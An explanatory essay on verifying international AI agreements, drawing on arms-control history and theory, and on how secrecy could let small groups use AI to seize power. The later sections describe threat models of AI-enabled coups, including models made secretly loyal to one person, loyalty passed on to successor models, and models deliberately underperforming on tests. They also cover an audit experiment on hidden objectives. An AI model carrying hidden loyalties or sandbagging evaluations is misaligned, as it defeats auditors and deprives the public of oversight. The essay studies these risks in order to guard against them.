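# Transparency between states about AI, and how to have it without concentrating power

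## What states would need to know about each other's AI

Transparency between states about AI is the ability of one government to learn what another government, and the companies on its territory, are doing with the most advanced AI systems. It matters chiefly for agreements, because two states that promise each other to limit the size of their AI projects, or to give up some dangerous use, will each want to know whether the other keeps the promise. Specialists call this checking verification. Much of the thinking about it comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, but AI is more awkward to verify than missiles because private companies do most of the work and the computers that serve ordinary customers can also run a secret project.

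### How an advanced model is made and run

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three inputs to such a model. Data is the text and other media from which the model learns. Algorithms are the code that turns data into a working model. Compute is the processing power this requires, and it comes mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres.

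Training starts with pretraining, in which chips adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to do things such as solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Running the model to answer requests is called inference.

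According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 chip does about three times the work of an A100, so the same training would have needed roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents (the usual unit for comparing chips) for three months. The same article cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Training and inference can use the same hardware, and someone outside the building could not tell which was running.

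### What an outsider can see

Compute is easier for other states to observe than data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale development needs physical clusters of machines, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The most advanced AI chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print them.

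A satellite image gives another state the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may give an approximate idea of the hardware inside. Neither shows what the hardware is doing. Harack and colleagues regard this as the central problem, because the chips are general-purpose and the same data centre could be running a forbidden training run or answering everyday questions from a million people.

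Capability is even harder to see. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress that ended with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model stood well above the best model the company sold, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Until then the public had no measure of that gap. On the same day Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed them. So a state that knew exactly how many chips its rival owned could still misjudge how good the rival's AI was.

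### Levels of detail

What a state must reveal depends on what it has promised. The shallowest disclosure is how many chips it has and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which is in effect about how the United States and China would check on each other, treats locating compute as the first task. A chip count gives an upper bound on what a state could be doing, and it would be enough for an agreement that capped the total number of chips.

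An agreement that allows AI but forbids certain projects needs the next level of information, which is what the chips are computing. This includes whether a job is training or inference, how large it is, and perhaps which customer it is for. Chips are finite, so if a state can show that enough of its chip time went to permitted work, too little remains for a violation. The unexplained share has to be very small. A state with a million H100-equivalents that explained 99 per cent of their work would leave 10,000 H100-equivalents unexplained, which by the figures above is more than GPT-4 needed.

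States would also need to know what each other's models can do. To find out, one state would test the other's models, and it would have to be sure that it was testing the right model, that neither side's secrets leaked, and that the tests measured what they were meant to. The third condition is the hardest to meet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to offer a great deal of evidence and hope that the other side finds the evidence complete.

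The deepest level is knowing what data, code and methods a state's developers used to train their models. A ban on a hazardous kind of training data or technique would require this knowledge. It also includes algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share even their pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, and a loss curve reveals far less than the code would.

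Each step down is generally more intrusive than the one before, but there are exceptions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates a visit to count chips as invasive, but rates comparing a customer's declared use of compute with its line of business as non-invasive. The comparison concerns a deeper level than the count, but its result is much less certain. At any level, more access can give states more certainty, and negotiators would have to settle both the level and the amount of access.

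### Declarations, intelligence and cooperation

The easiest source of information about a state's AI is the state's own declaration of what it has and does, but a recent episode at a company shows the weakness of declarations. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, replied that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. Its writer still believes that something did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It seems right to weigh a declaration this way, by the penalty for lying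 and the chance of exposure. No court penalises rival states for lying to each other, so the weight given to their declarations has to depend mostly on the chance of exposure.

A state can use satellites, spies and hackers to check on another state without its consent. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century relied on this kind of unilateral verification alone, since nobody thought a naval build-up could be hidden. The parties to every nuclear arms control agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also relied on it. Harack and colleagues think it is too weak to be the only way of verifying rules about computation. Intelligence on what happens inside a data centre is intermittent, because the other side can improve its security. A government that catches a violation through a spy may also have to keep quiet about it to protect the spy. Unilateral verification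 is good at catching omissions, such as a large site missing from a declaration.

Cooperative verification requires the inspected state to take part. The prover tries to show that it complies, and the verifier examines the evidence. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two working models. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and backs them with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sorts substances into schedules by risk, inspects sites, and can carry out challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a particular place. The nuclear agency works by consent and cannot enforce anything on its own, and an AI agency would face the same limit. *How to Catch a GPU*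 (2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI, one of which lists as many as a hundred measures.

### Why agreement may depend on verification

States might tolerate this transparency because of what game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3.

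Repetition can rescue them. Let each state hold back for as long as it believes that the other does, and race for ever once it catches the other cheating. Call δ the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1, and call k the number of rounds for which cheating goes unnoticed. A cheat collects 5 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. Averaged over time, with later rounds discounted, restraint pays at least as well when

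3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k, which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/2.

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, restraint holds if cheating is detected within six rounds but breaks down if detection takes seven. If cheating is never detected, no amount of patience is enough. The payoffs are invented for the example, but Harack and colleagues also conclude, in a verbal argument, that each side must be able to detect the other's defection and that faster detection lets even impatient states cooperate. They add that detection without punishment achieves nothing, so an agreement also needs enforcement.

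The repeated game also depends on there being a next round. A government that expected a few months of secret work to give it a permanent lead would care little about punishment afterwards. In that case, the verifier has to find the violation before it succeeds. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and how often they must check depends partly on break-out time, the time a state would need to build a weapon.

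How much verification states demand from a treaty depends partly on how much a violation could hurt them. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification protocol. The great powers accepted this partly because they thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They considered germs less useful militarily than chemical weapons, and they had nuclear weapons in reserve. Harack and colleagues repeat a remark attributed to Richard Nixon, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The great powers also accepted it because effective checks would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. This is an instance of the transparency-security trade-off, in which the evidence a state gives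 to prove compliance can also make that state less safe.

AI seems to combine the harder parts of controlling chemical weapons and biotechnology. If governments come to see AI as decisive for military power, they will insist on checks, as they did for chemical weapons. But the things they would need to check are commercial, secret and useful for both peaceful and hostile ends, as in biotechnology.

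### Three audiences

Information about AI can be disclosed to the rival state, the home government or the public, and some of it may be suitable for only one of them. Companies already choose how much to tell different audiences. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The public learned less than METR did, because Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's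 work harder to check.

A rival state needs proof that the other side is complying with an agreement, and would also take its secrets if it could. The home government needs to know what its own companies are building, but a system for monitoring every data centre could also give it control of the technology and a view of what citizens do with it. The public, which here includes independent scientists, courts and competing firms, can check both governments only if it has some information too. The central question is whether the rival state can see enough to rely on an agreement without the home government gaining too much power or the public losing sight of what happens.

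The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published one detailed attempt at an answer, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is written as a scenario, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the plan rather than forecast it; they predict only what would follow if governments adopted it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The deal is meant to prevent humans from losing control of their AI systems and to stop a tiny group of people from using those systems to gain control of everyone else. A supplement, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, requires at a minimum that both governments can see how compute is used without having to trust each other, but it goes much further by proposing to publish nearly all AI research. Semafor's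 *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. That is a fair objection to the plan's chances of adoption, but it doesn't address whether the plan's mechanisms would work if governments did adopt it.

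## Why inspection can threaten the state that is inspected

A government that is keeping its promises may still refuse to let inspectors in. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons will also see its layout, its guards and whatever else it holds. If the inspector's country later fights the inspected one, that knowledge will help it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman base a theory of arms control on this problem.

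In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals pay for arms when they could negotiate the same settlement and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants its rival to believe it can open its territory to inspection until the rival is satisfied. They set out to explain why states seldom do that.

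### Enough access, but not too much

The paper's basic model has a prover, which might arm, and a verifier, which watches it. In each round the prover decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the verifier still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the prover is open. The verifier can respond at any time with war, sanctions, a coup attempt or its own arms build-up. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the verifier's prospects in such a conflict and worsen the prover's.

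Without a deal, the prover arms, and it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which both sides in the model take for granted. A rival that turns inspectors away may therefore be hiding only its weak points.

A deal has to make secret arming unattractive, which requires that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

δ is again the weight a state gives to the next round. S is what the deal saves the two states together, W is what the prover would have once armed, and V is what it would have if the verifier caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the largest reward the verifier could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the prover is caught cheating and loses it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from one round of secret arming, minus its cost. Faster or more powerful weapons raise the right-hand side, so the verifier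 needs a higher τ. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

The more the inspecting state (the verifier) learns about the inspected state (the prover), the better it would do in a conflict, and the larger the share of the benefits it needs to keep its side of the bargain. The prover also needs a share large enough to stop it from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If these two minimum shares add up to more than there is to divide, the deal fails. Inspectors therefore need enough access to deter the prover from cheating, but not so much that the verifier would exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, because the verifier cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned.

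One surprising result is that the two states could always make a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, even if the deal covered a weapon that would decide a war. With perfect monitoring, a prover that cheated would start the same contest that would have happened without a deal, and the verifier would be no further behind. The verifier therefore loses nothing by signing, and both states save money for as long as the deal lasts.

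### An illustration in numbers

This example is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state does better by complying when this is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 60 and L = 20, the verifier needs a detection chance above 0.75.

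Suppose the deal is worth 12 to the prover before subtracting the harm from what inspectors learn, and that this harm is 20p. The prover accepts only if 20p is less than 12, so p must be below 0.6. But deterring cheating requires p above 0.75, so no value of p meets both conditions. A compromise at 0.68 would satisfy neither side, because the prover could still profit from cheating and would suffer 13.6 in harm from disclosure, more than the deal is worth to it.

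Suppose engineers then find a method that reveals half as much for the same chance of detection, so that the harm is 10p. At p = 0.8 the harm is 8, the prover has a net gain of 4, and the verifier gets the assurance it needs. The two states can now make a deal without trusting each other more than before.

Governments could also triple the penalty to 60, which would lower the threshold to 0.5 and make even the more revealing method acceptable at p = 0.55. Or they could make cheating less valuable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already faces a hundred. The numerical example treats disclosure simply as a loss to the prover, whereas in their model the damage comes from the verifier's temptation to exploit what it knows.

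### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three contests that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War gives the most direct evidence of motive. UN inspectors had to establish whether it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Other countries could not check from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and parts of its weapons work came to light afterwards only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

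The places that inspectors most needed to see in Iraq were also the ones Saddam Hussein relied on for his safety. His Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and he lived in them. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On tapes captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

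Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is more than their evidence supports. The tapes are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors, but an American government that already wanted Saddam gone might have invaded even if it had been sure that Iraq had no banned weapons.

Between the world wars, the same governments negotiated over several kinds of arms at once, so the cases can be compared. Their treaties on large warships, signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, needed no inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Nobody had the same confidence about aircraft or armies. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription gave France a ready supply of skilled mechanics for its air force.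 Inspection could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had monitored German disarmament after the First World War and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the scheme had worked.

Britain still refused inspection. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty could accept this only because other countries didn't know. In the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and the government was particularly afraid that inspectors would show its ally how little the guarantee was worth. So a state may refuse inspection to hide weakness as well as strength. A government whose AI programme was less advanced than its rivals believed would have the same reason to refuse.

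The Cold War evidence is richer but harder to interpret. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare the failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers with the SALT I agreement of 1972. American negotiators insisted on inspections in 1964, though some American officials thought Washington would find them no more acceptable than Moscow would. By the time of SALT I, missile silos could be counted from satellite images, and the two sides limited launchers instead of missiles because launchers were visible in those images. Better satellites are a plausible reason for the success, but other things changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. And by the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad.

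The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections. Satellites could not track the small, mobile missiles it covered, so in the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American plants. They nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to the Soviets. The final treaty put permanent monitors at only one production site on each side.

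The Soviet site was at Votkinsk, where the factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American inspectors at the gate could weigh and measure departing rail cars. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they then used imaging devices to find the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister, so they could identify it without opening the canister. In March 1990, a dispute broke out over whether the X-ray scanner, CargoScan, was ready for use. Lifflander (2015) recounts in The Moscow Times that a missile left the plant during the dispute. The American protest was probably the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The two governments settled the dispute within the month by changing the equipment and procedures.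 The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty to inspection methods that revealed less and to a Soviet reassessment of the danger. The reassessment took place under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so we can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the politics. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that much of the secrecy protected the reputations of generals and did little for the country's defence.

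### Technology with many uses

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies to AI an explanation by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. They consider two factors. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If this is hard, inspectors need closer access to catch a violation. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one use will see many others. For example, an inspector in a drone factory might learn about commercial designs and a whole family of military drones that the treaty does not cover.

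| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that states checked from outside |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no verified limits |

Nuclear power is the most useful comparison. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. States let them in partly because a nuclear plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who see all of it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

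Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst position because its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and it is likely to be used everywhere. They expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that states regulate what others do with such technology instead of who has it, although states could then respond only after the damage is done. Their forecast is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies they studied are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, which AI resembles in many ways. Daley places the computing behind frontier AI in between, since a training cluster is fairly easy to see from outside but may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once.

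How much inspection threatens a state depends largely on what the agreement limits. A cap on the size of data centres would be closer to the naval treaties, while a ban on certain computations inside them would have all the difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### How inspectors have limited what they learn

Treaty negotiators have long limited what inspectors see. Their main procedure is managed access, in which the host may conceal sensitive things but has to resolve the inspectors' suspicions in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the steps of a challenge inspection.

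1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The convention's secretariat chooses a team that includes nobody from either country, and tells the accused state the location at least 12 hours before the team lands.
2. Within 12 hours of the landing, the accused state starts to record every vehicle that leaves the site, so that it cannot quietly remove the evidence. The inspectors take over the watch when they arrive.
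3. The accused state may dispute the boundary of the inspection, but any boundary it proposes must enclose the whole area that the accuser named. It has to bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. If they still disagree 72 hours after that, its proposed boundary stands.
4. The team must get access inside the requested area no later than 108 hours after landing. Before it enters, its hosts may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. They may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.
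5. Where the hosts have withheld something, they must make every reasonable effort to show that it is harmless. They might lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The team may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

When the team picks buildings at random, the host has to keep all of them free of violations, even though the team sees only a few. But the inspection procedure as a whole would need large changes for AI. Chemicals can leave traces in soil and waste water, which inspectors may sample, whereas an operator can stop a computation in seconds, long before four and a half days have passed. Hosts are also allowed to log off computers, and in a data centre those computers are what the team has come to examine.

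Even a glimpse of a nuclear warhead may reveal too much, so scientists developed the information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only the conclusion. The UK government (2010) describes a joint project with Norway, begun in 2007, to build one that checks the data against agreed criteria and gives a pass or a fail. In the version Hoibraten (2011) presents, a gamma-ray detector feeds a control unit, which turns on a green light if the object contains fissile material and a red one if it does not. According to *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, by Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), the device checks whether plutonium-239 is present and in what ratio to plutonium-240. The inspector never sees the full gamma-ray spectrum, which could reveal the warhead's design.

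Deciding who builds the box is difficult because the host could make it turn green for anything and the inspector could make it secretly store the spectrum. Britain and Norway agreed on a single design, and each country built a prototype from it. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design from American researchers that adds a one-way data path to the display and a watchdog circuit that reacts if someone opens the case. The British and Norwegian exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon, so it tested the procedure and the electronics but not how the device performs on a real warhead.

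A fixed camera has a known view and resolution, so both sides can agree in advance on what it will record. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) calls this demonstrable control. A human inspector provides less of it, because the host can decide where the inspector walks but can't control where the inspector looks or find out afterwards what he remembers. Familiar technology makes demonstrable control easier, because both sides understand it and neither has to expose its best equipment to prove what it does. AI analysis makes it harder, because a state can no longer be sure which information is harmless when a rival's software might combine small pieces into something valuable. The proposals to verify computation with special hardware or cryptography are attempts to obtain demonstrable control over data that AI might otherwise exploit.

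### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws on arms control for its methods but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, in which each superpower accepted that it was vulnerable to the other. An AI race might instead end with one state holding a lead that no other state could reverse. Monitoring warns the trailing state and so weakens the leader's advantage, which means a leader that expected to win permanently would have no reason to agree to it.

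In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an enormous prize need not rule out a deal. Suppose the gain from cheating in the numerical example rises from 60 to 1,980. The verifier then needs a chance of detecting cheating above 0.99. The prover would lose about 20 under the more revealing method, far more than the 12 that the deal is worth, but only about 10 under the more discreet one. Very high stakes therefore call for monitoring that is nearly perfect and reveals very little, which is technically very difficult but not impossible in principle.

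Coe and Vaynman's model treats arming as a pure expense, so two states that give it up always have savings to share. That may not hold for AI, which also earns money and does useful work, so both countries could lose a great deal by limiting it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a note that their model leaves out deals that restrict valuable civilian activity, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to make interwar armies easier to check. If the leading state expects more from the race than from the deal, the deal would leave it worse off, and better inspection would not change that. The other state could offer compensation, but it would have to match what the leader hoped to win. Daley's objection therefore holds for a leader that is confident of a lasting victory. It is much weaker if neither side can be sure that a lead would last, and Daley thinks limited monitoring is plausible in that case.

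The historical evidence is mixed on whether states need parity before they will accept inspection. The Soviet Union had reason to reject the 1964 freeze while it was behind. But under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that renounced nuclear weapons accepted inspectors even though other members kept their weapons. Pressure and concessions from the superpowers helped to persuade them. A leading AI power might get weaker states to accept inspection in the same way, but that would not give it a reason to open its own data centres.

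Inspection would pose another problem even between equals. Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder, because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the data states hand over to prove compliance. A series of innocuous reports on chip use, combined with power records and job advertisements, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state responds by handing over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which revives the fear of spying.

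Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often they might mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but not how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley proposes what he calls filterability. Inspectors should collect data in a form that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they kept. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government's intelligence services. He wants engineers from both sides to start testing it before negotiators fix their positions, as seismologists did for the later comprehensive test ban. The seismologists took two decades,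 and Daley thinks there is far less time for AI.

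## How secrecy and openness affect who holds power

Inspections that satisfy two governments could still leave everyone else in danger. The United States and China might learn all they needed to know about each other's data centres while a small group in either country prepared to use advanced AI against its fellow citizens. Some researchers think secrecy would let such a group succeed. Others fear the remedy more, because an authority that can find and stop all large-scale AI work may itself be impossible to resist.

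### Why a coup needs other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check on power.

A coup needs few active participants. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. The plotters mainly need the rest of the army to stand aside. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they achieve this. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side. So the plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers who hate the coup conclude that they are alone, and a tenth of the army can prevail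 even when a majority opposes the coup.

Transparency is more useful when people know that others have the same information. A hundred officials who each know privately of a plot may do nothing, because none knows that the others know too. When a fact is public, people can count on one another to act on it.

Writing in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could make a coup easier. All three involve AI much more capable than the systems of that time.

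### Workforces loyal to one leader

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. If the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. He may not even have to hide how the robots are programmed. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots to obey the commander-in-chief might be completely legal under current law.

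To notice this in time, people outside the chain of command would need to see how the developer wants the system to behave, especially when an order conflicts with the law, and how reliably it behaves that way in tests. Developers set out the intended behaviour in a model spec. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to see the full spec of a military system and the public to see a redacted version. They also want legislators from every major party to have any information that developers must keep from the public. This disclosure has to happen before the army deploys the robots. Even if people see the problem in time, they may not be able to stop it. In another scenario, a popular president installs loyal AI throughout the executive branch despite resignations and an outcry in the press, and the courts allow it.

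### Secret loyalties

The head of an AI company could also make its models secretly loyal to him. If the company's AI already did most of the work of developing new models, he could instruct it to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to its successors. Eventually an army might buy weapons controlled by AI that answered to him. No model spec would reveal this, since the models would follow the spec until they acted on that loyalty.

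To check a model for hidden objectives, an auditor would have to examine the training data, the training code and its change history, and the model's internals. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and others in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Publishing training records would let more people check for hidden objectives.

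The auditors also need AI about as good as the developer's. If one project were far ahead of the rest, only its own AI could do the audit, and that AI might share the secret loyalty. This is one of the paper's main arguments against a single national AI project. With several projects of similar strength, one company's AI could monitor another's.

Some secrecy helps guard against hidden loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that staff who could read the code of the tests for these loyalties could train a model to pass them, so a company has good reason to separate the people who train its models from the people who test them. He also thinks a loyalty might not spread as easily as the scenario suggests. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors would review the designs, so the company's general model might not keep control of everything it helped to build.

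### Exclusive access

A small group with sole access to the most capable models may not need AI in the army to gain power. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. An executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, claiming it would make him more productive, and a president could demand one by citing national security. Either could then use it to plan political strategy, break into military systems or design weapons.

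The group's lead would depend on the pace of AI progress. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, nine times the recent pace. At that speed, a competitor four months behind would trail by about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Outsiders would have to know what the unreleased models can do, who is using them and for what, and how much compute each user gets. Davidson and colleagues would give this information to many of the project's employees, to both the executive and the legislature, and to independent auditors. They would also need it quickly. When Anthropic published its chart of unreleased models in December 2026, the oldest of the three was about four months old. At the pace Davidson considers possible, the lead would already be overwhelming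 by then. Test scores could also mislead, because a secretly loyal model could do badly on purpose, so it would help auditors to compare the scores with the compute used to build the model.

Knowing about a powerful model doesn't give anyone the means to oppose its owner. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share access too, in ways that depend on how dangerous each capability is. Hacking tools would go first to the people who defend critical systems. Few people should be able to use AI to design weapons, and several government bodies would oversee that work. AI that gives strategic advice would go to as many people as possible, including all political parties.

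Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, but called the figure "very made up". He reached it loosely, by supposing two steps with a chance of roughly 40 per cent each, which would give 16 per cent. The figure is more useful as a sign that he takes the danger seriously than as an estimate of its size.

Power could also concentrate without a coup, as his co-author Rose Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Once AI does most paid work, people can no longer threaten to strike, and governments no longer depend on their taxes. Elections might continue while biased AI helped parties choose their candidates and a few oligarchs decided foreign policy. No single event would alert the public, so people would need continuous information about what AI can do, who controls the compute and what deals companies make with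 governments, little of which Hadshar expects to be visible by default.

### The case against secret projects

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, expects the first company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret for some months while using it to build something stronger. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The company's leaders would fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash and speed up competitors. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already part of it would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

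A few dozen people would then judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, who could use the AI, and for what purposes. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely believe, wrongly, that a dangerous system was under control. If they did control it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Secrecy makes each of the three routes to concentrated power easier. People can't object that a model obeys one person if they don't know its instructions. When secrecy keeps a project's staff tiny, few people could notice tampering. A secret project also has exclusive access to its AI for as long as the secret lasts.

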